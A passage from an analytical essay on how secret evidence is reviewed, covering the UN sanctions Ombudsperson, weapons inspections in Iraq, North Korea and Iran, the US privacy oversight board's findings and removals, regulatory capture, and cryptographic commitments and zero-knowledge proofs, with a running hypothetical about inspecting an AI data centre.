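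The Ombudsperson considers whether there is a reasonable and credible basis for the listing today, and does not rule on whether the original decision was right. States can accept the result more easily because nobody has to admit a mistake. Someone listed in error may also be removed without ever being told that the listing was a mistake.

By late March 2025 the committee had decided 105 cases that went through the whole procedure, granting 72 requests and refusing 33, according to the UN Office of the Ombudsperson's *Rapport du Bureau du Médiateur* (2025). The successful requests took 67 people and 28 organisations off the list. A success rate of more than two-thirds is high for a review of secret evidence, but it does not show how many of all listings are unfounded, because people with a good case are more likely to apply and some of those who succeeded may once have had links to al-Qaeda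 that they later broke. The office had accepted only 112 requests in total, and it suspects that many listed people have never heard of it.

Biersteker and van den Herik count 51 court challenges to UN listings worldwide since 2000, but none to a terrorism listing since 2016. They take the lack of recent terrorism challenges as a sign that the office works and that courts recognise it. That is plausible, but fighters in hiding are also unlikely to go to court.

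### What states show the Ombudsperson

The Ombudsperson has no right to see classified material and has to negotiate access country by country. By 2025 the office had 22 agreements or standing arrangements, plus a one-off arrangement with Syria. The UN Office of the Ombudsperson's *Arrangements/Agreements for Access to Confidential/Classified/Sensitive Information* lists Britain and France but not Russia or China. The United States, which had proposed many of the early names on the sanctions list, signed only in November 2015, three years after Kadi was removed from it.

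An arrangement governs how the Ombudsperson may use secret material, but it does not oblige a state to provide anything in a particular case. In the two cases that ended between late March and late September 2024, seven states did not reply to the office. Replies from states that had proposed names ranged from a bare statement of their position to detailed information.

However, once the listed person has given an explanation, the Ombudsperson expects governments that want to keep the listing to answer it with more than the published summary. If they withhold their evidence and offer nothing more, the Ombudsperson may well recommend removing the name.

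The public sees much less than the parties do, because the reports are confidential even when the person wins. In 2024 the Ombudsperson suggested publishing redacted reports on people who had come off the list, but worried that governments would share less if they expected publication.

Most people under UN sanctions cannot use this procedure. In 2024, 520 of the 864 individual listings came under other programmes, such as those for Libya and North Korea, and the Focal Point handled them. In July 2024, the Security Council gave that office the power to gather information and pass questions between the listed person and governments. But it still cannot make an explicit recommendation, so no name is removed from a list by default.

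### A consultant's contract

Richard Malanjum, a former chief justice of Malaysia, became Ombudsperson in 2022. In November 2023 he told the committee that his office's structure and contracts did not fully guarantee its independence. In the same remarks (UN Office of the Ombudsperson, 2023), he stressed that no one had ever approached him, directly or indirectly, about how to do his work or what to recommend. In his September 2024 report, he repeated that the UN's measures so far had not solved the structural problems.

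The UN employs the Ombudsperson as a consultant. By March 2025 the contract depended on budget approval, and the organisation could not guarantee funding for longer periods. In one case the UN told the office that it had no money for travel, so Malanjum had to cancel interviews with the listed person and a character witness, and meetings with officials in the country's capital. The committee allowed him two more months, and he made the trip once money became available. Slow translation also delayed decisions.

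On March 4, 2025, Malanjum resigned, effective October 1. The United Nations' *Letter dated 21 June 2024 from the Secretary-General* (2024) had extended his appointment to February 2027. His report gives no reason for leaving, so it does not show that he resigned in protest. But the Ombudsperson has no deputy to take over if a successor is late. After an earlier Ombudsperson left in 2017, the post was empty for almost a year.

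The office recommended dozens of removals that some of the states involved presumably disliked, and the Security Council accepted every one. Nothing here suggests that governments dictated results. The weakness is the budget, because a cancelled flight can delay a case for months, and without an interview the Ombudsperson is less able to judge whether the person is telling the truth.

### American spying through the Iraq commission

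The sanctions committee has to base its decisions largely on what states tell it, while arms inspectors can go and look for themselves. After the 1991 Gulf War, the Security Council created a Special Commission (UNSCOM) to find and destroy Iraq's chemical and biological weapons and its longer-range missiles. Governments lent it experts and gave it intelligence, and the United States flew U-2 spy planes on its behalf.

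The arrangement worked well at first. After a tip, reportedly from Israel, inspectors looked into Iraq's purchases of growth medium, the nutrient used to grow bacteria. They asked the foreign suppliers for their records, which showed that Iraq had imported about 39 tonnes in the late 1980s, far more than its hospitals could use. Iraqi officials could not account for some 17 tonnes. In July 1995 they admitted that Iraq had produced biological warfare agents. By then the commission could rely on commercial records, so the source of the tip no longer mattered.

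Iraq also moved documents and equipment shortly before inspectors arrived. To find out how, UNSCOM began in 1996 to intercept the radio traffic of the security units it suspected. It lacked the equipment and codebreakers to do this alone, so it relied on American, British and Israeli help. In 1998 the United States took over much of the operation.

In early 1999 the Washington Post reported that American intelligence technicians had hidden listening devices in the relay stations that carried pictures from UNSCOM's monitoring cameras, and had used them to eavesdrop on the Iraqi military without telling the commission. The intercepts could help the United States choose bombing targets or undermine the Iraqi government, neither of which was part of UNSCOM's mandate.

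The inspectors had already left in December 1998, just before American and British air strikes. Iraq had stopped cooperating weeks earlier and had for years accused them of spying, so the revelations did not cause the breakdown. But they showed that Iraq had been partly right, and they made it much harder to argue for sending the same commission back. A year later the Security Council replaced it with UNMOVIC, whose inspectors were UN employees rather than staff on loan from governments. Its head, Hans Blix, welcomed tips from intelligence agencies but insisted that UNMOVIC pass no information back to them. Neither commission had inspectors working in Iraq for almost four years after the 1998 departure.

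An AI inspector might be an even more attractive recruit for a spy agency, because someone with access to a data centre could copy a valuable model. A company might refuse entry to hide a prohibited training run, or because it reasonably fears theft.

### Satellite photographs of North Korea

The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) checks that countries do not divert nuclear material to weapons. In 1992 North Korea told the agency that it had separated about 90 grams of plutonium, all on one occasion in 1990. Inspectors took samples at the Yongbyon nuclear complex. The chemistry of the samples indicated that North Korea had separated plutonium several times, so it might have had much more than it declared.

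American satellites had photographed two sites near the complex that seemed to hold waste from this work. Waste samples could have shown how much plutonium the country had made. Blix, who ran the IAEA at the time, asked to inspect both sites, but North Korea refused, saying they were military facilities unrelated to its nuclear programme. In February 1993 the United States let the agency show the photographs to its governing board in a closed session. Some showed the North Koreans burying and disguising one of the sites.

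North Korea complained that the agency was using intelligence from a hostile country. The board nevertheless called on North Korea to admit the inspectors. In March North Korea announced that it would leave the Non-Proliferation Treaty, and on April 1 the board found it in breach of its inspection agreement and referred the case to the Security Council.

The photographs could not prove what was underground, and board members from countries without spy satellites could not verify them. But the board did not have to treat them as proof. The agency's own samples contradicted North Korea's declaration, and the photographs showed where to look for an explanation. North Korea's refusal to allow access was a breach that every member could see for itself. The agency never carried out the inspection, so it could not determine how much plutonium the country had made.

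### The forged letters from Niger

Before the invasion of Iraq in March 2003, the American government argued that Saddam Hussein was rebuilding his nuclear programme. In January President George W. Bush told Congress that, according to the British government, Iraq had recently sought uranium in Africa. The IAEA asked for the evidence. On February 4 the United States gave the agency copies of letters about a supposed sale of 500 tonnes of uranium from Niger, and said in a note that it could not confirm the reports.

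The agency's staff compared the letters with genuine correspondence from Niger's government and looked up names and dates on the internet. One letter, dated October 2000, bore the name of a foreign minister who had left office in 1989. Another cited a 1965 constitution, although Niger had adopted a new one in 1999. On March 7, Mohamed ElBaradei, who had succeeded Blix as head of the IAEA, told the Security Council that the documents were "not authentic".

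American officials had been able to read the letters since October 2002, and a State Department analyst had doubted them at once. Anyone who checked the letters against public facts could easily find the mistakes, but the claim had circulated for months in intelligence summaries whose readers did not have the originals. In July the White House conceded that the sentence should not have been in the president's speech. A British inquiry later defended the wording because Britain had other intelligence that Iraq had sought uranium, though none of it showed that Iraq had bought any.

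Inspectors tested another American claim by visiting the site. On February 5 Secretary of State Colin Powell told the Security Council that Iraq had mobile laboratories for biological weapons. The claim came mainly from an Iraqi defector code-named Curveball. German intelligence was protecting him, and American officers had not been able to question him properly. A few days later UNMOVIC's inspectors went to the site he had described. They found a solid wall where he had said trucks drove in and out, and their samples showed no trace of biological weapons. In 2011 he admitted that he had made the story up.

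The inspectors' findings did not stop the war. Four days before the invasion began, Vice President Dick Cheney dismissed ElBaradei's overall judgment on Iraq's nuclear programme, saying on television, "I think Mr. ElBaradei frankly is wrong." An international body can expose bad intelligence, but a powerful state that has already made up its mind can act anyway. ElBaradei's correction would have carried more weight if the war had required the Security Council's approval and the United States had accepted that requirement.

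### The disputed documents on Iran

In 2005 American officials showed the IAEA documents from a laptop reportedly smuggled out of Iran. They described work on high explosives, a uranium compound and a missile warhead that seemed designed to carry a nuclear weapon. Iran accepted that some of the people and institutions named in the documents were real but called the documents forgeries.

For years the agency could not properly debate the documents with Iran. It had received much of the material only in electronic form, and the states that supplied the material had not allowed the agency to give Iran copies. Iranian officials could look at some of the documents but could not have their own experts examine them. ElBaradei repeatedly asked those states to relax the restrictions. The restrictions may have protected a source, but they also gave Iran a defensible reason for not answering in detail.

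When the IAEA set out its case on Iran in November 2011, it had information from more than ten countries as well as its own interviews, procurement records and satellite images. It judged the material "overall, credible", mainly because independent sources agreed. Agreement between sources is a better test than the reputation of one intelligence service, but it can mislead if several services received the same story from the same person. In December 2015 the agency concluded that Iran had run a coordinated effort on nuclear weapons before the end of 2003, which had not gone beyond feasibility studies and the acquisition of some technical skills. The board then closed its inquiry, although no one had settled whether every document was genuine.

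In 2018 Israeli agents stole part of Iran's nuclear archive from a warehouse in Tehran. That September, Israel's prime minister, Benjamin Netanyahu, publicly named another site in the city, Turquzabad, where he said Iran had stored nuclear equipment and material. IAEA inspectors took samples there in February 2019. Satellite images suggested that people had already removed containers and scraped the ground, but the laboratories still found particles of processed uranium. Iran had never declared any nuclear material at the site, and the agency found its explanations technically unconvincing. Iran had to explain the uranium even if it dismissed the archive as an Israeli fabrication.

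The board formally found Iran in breach of its obligations on June 12, 2025, partly because of the unexplained uranium. Israel began bombing Iranian nuclear and military sites the next day. Iran accused the agency of preparing the way for the attack and suspended cooperation. Even a well-supported finding can damage an inspectorate if the state that supplied the lead then goes to war, because the next country inspected will question the inspectors' purpose.

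### When a lead can become evidence

A lead only has to be good enough to justify looking. If it is wrong, inspectors waste a visit and the people inspected lose some time. Blix later said that intelligence tips had led his teams to something relevant at only three sites in Iraq, and that they found no weapons of mass destruction at any of them. Using the tips as leads did little harm, and their poor record was useful information, but treating them as proof helped to justify an invasion.

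Inspectors can turn a lead into evidence most easily when the suspected activity leaves traces that the state cannot remove, even if it is warned. Uranium particles remain after a building has been cleaned, and a foreign supplier keeps invoices that the buyer cannot destroy. The inspectors also need a legal right to enter, samples they have collected themselves, and laboratories that the accused state has no particular reason to distrust. Everyone can then argue about the sample without anyone having to name the informant.

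If a state delays sharing its intelligence, inspectors may lose the chance to check it. In September 2007 Israel bombed a building in the Syrian desert that it believed to be a nuclear reactor. The United States did not give the IAEA its intelligence until April 2008. By the time inspectors arrived in June, Syria had cleared away the ruins and put up a new building. The inspectors found some uranium particles, but the agency did not conclude until 2011 that the destroyed building had "very likely" been a reactor. ElBaradei criticised both the bombing and the delay in sharing the intelligence, because his inspectors could have settled the matter while the building was standing.

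A visit cannot test some accusations. If people in a Bosnian bank discussed an attack, an inspector will find no sign of it there years later. A visit also cannot test most claims about what someone intends or whom they support, so terrorism sanctions rest heavily on intelligence. The Ombudsperson's interview partly substitutes for an inspection because it lets the accused person supply facts that the file lacks.

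The visit may also reveal the source. If inspectors walk straight to the right room, the managers will conclude that somebody talked. An authority can reduce this risk by visiting several sites, by searching more of the building than it needs to, or by waiting for a routine inspection. All of these take time, and none of them protects a source who is one of very few people with access to the information.

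The data-centre case is well suited to inspection, which proposals for AI treaties also envisage. Large training runs use a lot of electricity and leave logs and saved copies of the model. But the company could delete the files in far less time than Syria needed to clear a building site, so inspectors would have to arrive without warning or have the machines preserved at once. The authority could order a brief freeze based on the engineer's report and the intercepted message, and require evidence from the site before making the shutdown permanent. Refusing to let inspectors in could itself be a breach, provided that the rules had made it one in advance and protected the company's trade secrets.

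If the inspectors found nothing but a permitted model, the authority would have only a report it could not show and a message the managers might be able to explain. It could lift the freeze, or keep the building closed on evidence that no outsider could check, as the EU did when it kept Kadi's money frozen.

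## Capture, and what makes a secret review believable

Outsiders cannot read the file on the data centre, so they have to rely on somebody who can. Suppose a cleared reviewer reads the engineer's report and the intercepted message, and announces that the shutdown was justified. Outsiders have reason to believe the announcement only if the reviewer would have objected to a bad order.

A captured overseer serves the interests of the body it oversees instead of those it was set up to protect, so it would not object to what that body does. The idea comes from the study of economic regulation. In 1971 the economist George Stigler argued that industries generally obtain the regulation they want, and that it operates mainly for their benefit. Daniel Carpenter and David Moss, who edited the book *Preventing Regulatory Capture*, set a stricter test that requires evidence that policy has moved away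 from the public interest, and that the industry intended and caused the shift. Secrecy makes both hard to prove, because outsiders cannot see the policy or the conversations in which an agency might have shaped it.

### Weakness, ignorance and honest agreement

Critics often call an overseer captured when it is in fact weak or uninformed. It may also have approved a measure because the measure was right. A weak overseer finds the fault but cannot get it corrected. The Norwegian committee, for example, can criticise an intelligence service but not stop it. An uninformed overseer would object if it knew the facts. The American surveillance court approved the FBI's search procedures for ten years without knowing about a filter in the bureau's software, and nothing suggests that the judges were trying to please the FBI.

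In the data-centre case, all of these reviewers might publish the same sentence saying that the order was lawful, but the right response to each is different. A weak reviewer needs more power, and an ignorant one needs to talk to the company's engineers. Neither would help with a captured reviewer. An honest reviewer who agrees with the authority needs no remedy, and replacing them with someone more hostile would make the review less accurate.

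### How reviewers lose their independence

The authority's main advantage is that it writes the file. It decides which of the engineer's messages go into the summary, how confidently to describe them, and whether to mention that the engineer had a grudge against the managers. A reviewer who reads such summaries for years may come to see cases as the authority does. Legislators faced the same difficulty when they debated renewing section 702 in April 2026. *Congress Still Has a Chance To Curb Section 702 Surveillance Abuses* (Tuccille, 2026) quotes Patrick Eddington of the Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, who complained that legislators had to rely on "classified threat vignettes produced by the agencies seeking reauthorization".

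The agency often also controls who may read the file. It can withdraw a reviewer's clearance for security reasons that nobody outside can examine. It may never need to, since a reviewer who wants the clearance renewed already has a reason to avoid quarrels. Review bodies also tend to borrow cleared technical staff from the agencies, because few other people have the skills, and someone on a two-year loan knows that the agency will decide their next promotion. If reviewers work in the agency's building, it can also read their notes, as Senate staff found when CIA employees searched their files.

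Most people who understand intelligence work have done some of it. The law professor James Kwak uses the term "cultural capture" for influence that works through shared identity, status and friendships, without bribes or threats. Some closeness is unavoidable and useful, because an overseer has to know the people who run compliance. In January 2026 Beth Williams, the last remaining member of PCLOB, the privacy oversight board, spoke to NSA staff for the agency's privacy day. According to PCLOB's *Events and Press*, she stressed that the board's work and the agency's compliance work together build public trust in the intelligence agencies. An overseer who regards that trust as a shared project may find it harder to publish something that damages it.

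Dismissing reviewers is a cruder method, and it also affects those who keep their jobs. Short contracts can have the same effect with less publicity, because nobody has to give a reason for not renewing one.

Reviewers in other fields can resist such pressure by going to the public. A food inspector whose boss buries a report can show a journalist the photographs. A cleared reviewer can only say that something is wrong, as Senator Wyden does, and hope that people remember earlier warnings that proved correct. Even a resignation in protest means little to outsiders if the reviewer is not allowed to explain it.

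### Sagar's argument for leaks

The political theorist Rahul Sagar (2013), in *Secrets and Leaks*, doubts that cleared overseers can solve the problem. Judges and legislators lack the relevant information and cannot easily estimate what harm a disclosure would do, so they tend to defer to the president. Sagar argues that showing everything to a few trusted legislators would shift the public's suspicion to them, because "their own conduct as overseers is shielded from public view" (quoted in the Claremont Review of Books). Appointing another group to watch the legislators would not help, since its members would also be sworn to secrecy.

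Sagar concludes that a democracy must rely partly on leaks. Legislators who receive secret briefings cannot lawfully disclose what they hear or open a public inquiry into it, but they investigate well once someone else has made the matter public. The CIA's *Secrets and Leaks*, a review of Sagar's book in the agency's journal, summarises this part of the argument without dismissing it.

Steven Aftergood's *Secrets and Leaks* (2014), a review of Sagar's book of the same title, sets out Sagar's five conditions for a justified leak. It must reveal an abuse of public authority, rest on clear and convincing evidence, pose no disproportionate threat to public safety, and be as limited as possible. The leaker must also act openly, though Sagar drops this requirement for gross wrongdoing. For example, an analyst at the enforcement authority might find a memo showing that its director knew a competitor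 had paid the engineer. Leaking the memo with the names removed could meet the conditions, but leaking the whole informant file would not.

Sagar calls this remedy "bitter medicine". Leakers choose what to reveal, often for their own purposes, and the public cannot be sure which disclosures are reliable. So leaks also require people to trust a stranger with access to secrets. Their one advantage over a cleared reviewer's verdict is that a leaked document can be authentic even if the leaker's motives are bad. Aftergood thought Edward Snowden had met most and perhaps all of the conditions, although officials disputed the harm he did and he took far more than the phone-records order.

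Aftergood also thinks Sagar gives up on official review too quickly. An American panel of officials hears appeals against agencies' decisions to keep documents classified. Between 1996 and 2012 it completely overturned 27% of the decisions it reviewed and partly overturned another 41%, even though all its members belonged to the executive branch and, by Sagar's reasoning, had little incentive to favour openness.

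That record is good evidence against the claim that secret reviewers always defer. It is weaker evidence about live operations, because the panel dealt with documents that somebody had already identified and requested, and releasing an old report is easier for an agency to accept than ending a programme. Sagar is right that a cleared body shifts the problem of trust to the reviewers without removing it. The shift may still be worthwhile if the reviewers have different interests from the agency and a record that outsiders can judge.

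### What an approval tells an outsider

The value of a secret approval depends on how often the reviewer approves unjustified orders. In an invented example, an outsider believes that 70% of the authority's shutdown orders are justified, or 700 of every 1,000. A lax reviewer and a strict one would each approve 99% of the justified orders, but the lax one would also approve 90% of the unjustified orders, and the strict one only 30%.

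| Invented example, per 1,000 orders | Lax reviewer | Strict reviewer |
|---|---|---|
| Justified orders approved | 693 | 693 |
| Unjustified orders approved | 270 | 90 |
| All orders approved | 963 | 783 |
| Share of approved orders that are justified | about 72% | about 89% |

An outsider's confidence should rise from 70% to only about 72% when the lax reviewer approves an order, and to about 89% when the strict reviewer does. If the outsider thinks the reviewer is equally likely to be lax or strict, approval should raise that confidence to about 79%.

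The calculation is the same whether a reviewer is captured or ignorant, but refusals are still informative. The lax reviewer refuses 37 orders, 30 of them unjustified, so an order it refuses is about 81% likely to be unjustified. Outsiders should therefore pay attention when an overseer known to be friendly to an agency criticises it.

Outsiders can't tell from the overall approval rate whether a reviewer is lax. A strict reviewer would also approve about 96% of orders if 96% of them were justified, which is one reason the surveillance court's approval rates revealed so little about how strict it was. Outsiders need cases where the facts emerged in some other way. If a later inquiry shows that ten orders were baseless, they can check how many of those the reviewer approved. They can also check whether the reviewer distinguishes between measures, and whether people with different politics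 reach the same conclusion from the same file.

### The privacy board's two findings in 2014

PCLOB allows such a test because its members examined two NSA programmes within a few months. Congress created the board in 2004 inside the president's office. In 2007 the White House made more than 200 changes to the board's first report, and a Democratic member, Lanny Davis, resigned in protest. Congress then rebuilt the board as an independent agency with five members, no more than three from one party. The members can read classified files and publish reports, but cannot order an agency to do anything.

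In January 2014 the board published a report, backed by three of its five members, opposing the bulk collection of phone records. Its first recommendation, quoted by the digital rights group EFF (2014), raised constitutional concerns as well as statutory objections. According to a Reuters report relayed by the privacy professionals' association IAPP, the majority went further in its criticism than President Obama, who had appointed all five members. The two Republicans, Rachel Brand and Elisebeth Collins Cook, voted against ending the collection.

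That July the same five people issued PCLOB's *Report on the Surveillance Program Operated Pursuant to Section 702* (2014). They unanimously found the programme valuable and effective and saw no evidence of intentional abuse, according to ASIS International's *Oversight Board Finds Section 702 Program Constitutional* (2014). They accepted its core as reasonable under the Constitution but, in a passage reproduced by Just Security, wrote that some features came "close to the line", including the searches for particular Americans and the collection of messages that merely mentioned a target. The NSA stopped collecting such messages in 2017, and Congress later prohibited the practice.

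Capture is a poor explanation for this pair of findings. Members who served the NSA would have defended both programmes, and members who simply disliked surveillance would have condemned both. The members also don't seem to have mixed praise and blame just to appear balanced, since the majority published detailed legal reasons for rejecting the phone-records programme, and a federal appeals court agreed with the main ones the next year. The unanimous vote on section 702 was more credible because three of the members had just opposed the agency over phone records.

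But the board's success does not refute Sagar. Snowden's leaks had exposed both programmes in June 2013, before the board reported on either. The members could explain publicly what was wrong with the phone-records programme because its existence was no longer secret.

In 2023 the board's Democratic majority again opposed a president of its own party. It wanted to require the surveillance court's approval for searches of section 702 data for information about Americans. Biden administration officials warned that this could delay urgent terrorism and espionage investigations, as Eric Tucker reported for the Associated Press.

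### The removals of January 2025

On January 21, 2025, the day after President Trump returned to office, the White House emailed the board's Democratic members, telling them to resign within two days or lose their posts. Travis LeBlanc and Edward Felten, both of whom Trump had nominated in 2018, refused, and he removed them. The third Democrat, Sharon Bradford Franklin, also lost her seat but did not join their lawsuit. That left only Williams, a Republican, on a board that needs three members for a quorum.

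The two men argued that the removals were meant to deprive the board of a quorum and keep Congress and the public uninformed. The administration answered that the Constitution lets a president remove people who exercise executive authority, according to Nextgov's *Judge overturns firing of Democrats on intelligence and privacy oversight body* (2025).

The statute gives members six-year terms but does not specify whether the president may remove them early. On May 21, 2025, Judge Reggie Walton, who had once presided over the surveillance court, held that Congress had implicitly protected members from such removal because it designed the board as an independent body of experts. He ordered the government to treat both men as members. The government appealed, and on July 1 three appeals judges suspended his order.

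In *LeBlanc v. United States Privacy and Civil Liberties Oversight Board* (2025), the D.C. Circuit concluded that members of the board (PCLOB) had no protection from dismissal by the president. Senior officials normally serve at the president's pleasure, and Congress must use very clear language to change that. Courts have occasionally read a protection into a statute that lacked one, but only for bodies that decide cases. PCLOB analyses what agencies do and gives advice, so the judges thought this exception did not apply. By this reasoning, the board's lack of power over the agencies also made its members easier to dismiss.

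The full appeals court declined to reconsider the suspension. Members of Congress (2025) filed a brief supporting the two men, and the court scheduled a hearing for October 28. It then took the case off the calendar to wait for the Supreme Court's decision in a similar dispute over Slaughter, a member of the Federal Trade Commission (Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse, *LeBlanc v. United States Privacy and Civil Liberties Oversight Board*).

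On June 29, 2026, the Supreme Court decided that case for the president, six to three. The ruling overturned a 91-year-old precedent that had kept presidents from removing members of independent agencies (Hsu and Totenberg, 2026, *Supreme Court cements Trump's power over agencies long considered independent*). LeBlanc and Felten's case now looks harder to win, because even if the appeals court finds an implied protection in the statute, the government can argue that the Constitution forbids it.

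The case was still before the appeals court in mid-November 2026, when Hannah James (2026), in *Court Should Protect Independence of Privacy and Civil Liberties Watchdog*, urged the judges to uphold the board's independence. On November 17, a panel of that court considered how the Slaughter ruling affects removals from two little-known boards (Birle, 2026, *DC Circuit weighs Trump’s takeover of two agencies after Slaughter ruling*).

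Even a victory might not revive the board. Felten's term expired in January 2025, and the law allowed him to stay for at most another year. LeBlanc's term runs until January 2028. If he returned, he and Williams would still be one short of a quorum until the president nominated another member and the Senate confirmed them.

### A board of one

The board kept publishing after it lost its quorum, under a policy the full board had adopted in October 2024 that lets the staff finish and release work without a vote. In April 2026, less than three weeks before section 702 was due to expire, the staff released PCLOB's *Report on the Surveillance Program Operated Pursuant to Section 702* (2026), which named Williams as the only member. They concluded that the programme was one of the country's most valuable sources of foreign intelligence and that the 2024 reforms were helping. FBI searches for Americans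 had fallen by about 87% in two years. The staff partly welcomed the drop but worried that fear of audits and punishment was also deterring agents from searches they ought to run.

Nextgov's *Single-member surveillance watchdog backs 702 powers, raising independence questions* (2026) collected reactions to the report. Jake Laperruque of the Center for Democracy and Technology, a civil liberties group, called it "a BethCLOB report". The ACLU's Kia Hamadanchy attributed it to one member who put support for the administration and the intelligence agencies above everything else. A spokesperson for the board cited the 2024 policy. *A new report on section 702 of FISA* (2026), a post on The Volokh Conspiracy, a blog written mostly by law professors, found that the report's conclusions made a strong case for renewing section 702.

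The charge that Williams is captured is weaker than it sounds. She had already declined to join the majority's report in 2023, when a Democrat was president and her colleagues were still in office, so she did not adopt her views to keep her seat. The members in 2014 also found the programme valuable. The staff could cite the Justice Department's inspector general and the surveillance court for the claim that the FBI was complying better. They also disclosed the awkward rise in searches for politicians, journalists and similar people. Later in 2026 they published a report that found the FBI's method of ranking domestic terrorism threats lacked rigour and did little to direct its resources.

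Even if Williams is sincere, the board's approval can be worth much less than before. A president who can remove members can influence its conclusions by choosing who stays, without changing anybody's mind. In 2014 and 2023, readers could compare the majority's conclusions with those of members who had seen the same classified files and disagreed. In 2026, nobody was left to write a dissent. Williams had also published an article urging Congress to renew the programme, so outsiders learned little from a favourable report that they could not have guessed.

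### The Data Protection Review Court

Another American body had to convince foreigners. EU law generally lets companies send Europeans' personal data only to countries that give it protection "essentially equivalent" to the EU's own. In 2015 and 2020, the EU's Court of Justice struck down arrangements for transfers to the United States, in cases brought by the Austrian privacy campaigner Max Schrems. One of the court's main objections was that Europeans had no effective remedy against American surveillance.

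In October 2022 President Biden issued Executive Order 14086, which tightened the rules for intelligence agencies. The attorney general then created the Data Protection Review Court by regulation, according to eucrim's *General Court Confirms Adequacy of U.S. Data Protection*. Despite its name, the court sits within the Justice Department, not the judiciary.

A European who suspects unlawful surveillance complains to a national data protection authority, which forwards the complaint to Washington. An official in the office of the director of national intelligence investigates first. The person can then ask for a review by three of the court's judges, who read the classified record and may order the agencies to correct a violation. A special advocate presents the person's interests to the judges. Whatever the outcome, the person receives the same reply, stating that the judges either found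 no violation or ordered a remedy. Nobody can learn from it whether the complaint succeeded or whether any surveillance took place.

The attorney general chooses the judges from outside the government and can remove them only for reasons such as misconduct or incapacity. The first eight included Rajesh De and James Dempsey, both of whom knew surveillance from earlier government posts. De had been general counsel of the NSA, and Dempsey had voted against the phone-records programme as a member of the privacy board.

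Philippe Latombe, a member of the French parliament acting as a private citizen, asked the EU's General Court to annul the European Commission's 2023 decision to accept the new system. He argued that the review court was not really independent and that American agencies collected data in bulk without proper oversight. The General Court dismissed his case on September 3, 2025. According to SCL's *EU General Court rejects legal challenge to EU-US data transfer framework*, the judges relied on the safeguards for the review court's independence, including the limits on removal, and on the Commission's duty to keep monitoring the American system and to suspend or cancel its approval if necessary.

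These safeguards are useful evidence because European judges could read them without seeing any secrets. They are also promises by the government under review. A later attorney general can amend the regulation, and a president can revoke the order behind it.

The General Court also assessed American law as it stood in July 2023, when the privacy board, which the order gives a role in checking the complaints system, still had a quorum. The blog EU Law Analysis (2025) criticises this choice of date as a departure from the Court of Justice's earlier practice of looking at the situation at the time of the appeal. After his removal, LeBlanc discussed the risk to data transfers in Just Security's *“Fired” Member of U.S. Privacy Oversight Board*. The board has not abandoned its role, and Williams met the responsible EU commissioner in July 2026 to discuss it. But one member now does a job that the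 Europeans had expected a bipartisan group to do.

In *EU-US Data Transfers*, a first reaction from noyb, the group Schrems founded, he called Latombe's challenge narrow and expected a broader one to succeed. Latombe appealed on October 31, 2025, according to Digital Policy Alert's *Latombe filed appeal against General Court dismissal*. The appeal goes to the Court of Justice of the European Union, which rejected both earlier arrangements. Latombe wants the judgment set aside and the Commission's decision annulled, according to the court's official notice (2025).

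### Why adding members does little

Appointing more reviewers reduces the risk of capture if each member's independence depends on something different, because an agency then has to win over a majority of them. In another example with invented numbers, each reviewer has a 20% chance of being captured, regardless of what happens to the others. On a board of five, a majority is then captured only about 6% of the time.

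The risk rises if one cause can capture every member at once, such as an official who controls all their appointments, clearances and salaries. If there is a 15% chance of this, the board is captured in that 15% of cases plus about 6% of the remaining 85%, or roughly 20% overall. The shared cause removes almost all the benefit of having five members instead of one independent reviewer.

Enlarging the board from five members to nine lowers the risk only from about 20% to about 17%, and no number of members can bring it below 15%. A larger board also means that more people know the secrets. If each member has a 2% chance of leaking in a given year, the chance of at least one leak rises from about 10% with five members to about 17% with nine. Sagar might defend some of those leaks, but a member could just as easily sell the engineer's name.

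Reducing the shared risk of capture is more effective. If rival governments each chose and paid different members, and no single official could dismiss them all, that risk might drop from 15% to 5%. A board of five would then have a captured majority just over 10% of the time, and no one new would have to see the file.

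## Cryptographic proofs about secret decisions

When a cleared reviewer announces that the data-centre shutdown was lawful, outsiders have to take several claims on trust. Some concern the engineer's honesty or the reviewer's judgment. Others concern the record, such as whether the order existed before the shutdown and whether anyone has changed it since. Cryptographers have worked out how an authority could prove the claims about the record to anyone without disclosing the file.

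### Commitments, proofs and shared sums

A cryptographic commitment works like a sealed envelope left in public view. The authority takes the text of its order, adds a long random number, and runs both through a public formula that produces a short code. It publishes the code and keeps the text and the number secret. Nobody can work out the text from the code. If the authority later releases the text and the number, anyone can rerun the formula and check whether the code matches, because changing even one word would produce a different code.

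The random number matters because many official decisions have only a few possible values. Without it, if the text were just "approved" or "refused", an outsider could run the formula on both words and see which code matched.

A zero-knowledge proof shows that a statement about hidden data is true without revealing anything else about the data. *Verification Dilemmas in Law and the Promise of Zero-Knowledge Proofs* (Bamberger, Canetti and colleagues, 2022) gives the example of people proving that they are adults without revealing their names or birthdays. A simple game shows the principle. Ana wants to convince Ben, who is colour-blind, that one of his two balls is red and the other green, without telling him which is which. Ben puts the balls behind his back, swaps them or doesn't, and shows them again. Ana tells him whether he swapped them. If the balls were the same colour, she could only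 guess, and her chance of guessing right 20 times in a row would be just under one in a million. So 20 correct answers convince Ben that the colours differ, but he still can't tell which ball is red.

Computers run similar games using numbers. In newer versions, the person making the claim publishes one short string of data, which anyone can use to check the claim without asking further questions.

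Multi-party computation lets several people calculate a result from their combined data without showing one another their own. Suppose three judges want to publish the total number of secret orders they issued without revealing their individual figures. Each judge splits their figure into three random-looking numbers that add up to it and sends one to each of three servers.

| | Orders issued | Server 1 | Server 2 | Server 3 |
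|---|---|---|---|---|
| Judge A | 4 | 15 | −20 | 9 |
| Judge B | 7 | −3 | 6 | 4 |
| Judge C | 2 | 8 | 1 | −7 |
| Total | 13 | 20 | −13 | 6 |

Each server sees only its own column and publishes only the sum of that column. The three sums add up to 13, the correct total. Real systems use numbers that wrap around like the hours on a clock, so that a single share carries no information. The total can still reveal individual figures. If there were only two judges, each could subtract their own figure from the total and learn the other's.

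### Proving compliance with a hidden rule

*Public Accountability vs. Secret Laws* (Goldwasser and Park, 2017) proposes using cryptographic commitments and zero-knowledge proofs to check agencies whose rules are classified. Its main application is the US Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Court.

The court commits to its secret ruling, and the agency commits to a record of each action it takes under that ruling. The resulting codes go onto a blockchain, a shared public record whose past entries nobody can alter, so the agency cannot back-date a record. The agency then publishes a proof that the record behind one code complies with the rule behind another. Anyone can check the proof without seeing the record or the rule. Agencies must also account for records they delete. In one variant, an agency has to pay a fee that depends on what a record contains, such as a penalty for breaking a regulation,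 while the record stays secret.

Goldwasser and Park chose methods that keep the contents hidden even from someone with unlimited computing power. This suits an informant's name, which may have to stay secret for decades. The choice has looked more prudent since 2026, when AI companies told the American government that they had found weaknesses in cryptography. But someone with enough computing power could pass off a different text as the one behind the code, which would make the record untrustworthy even though the original contents stayed secret.

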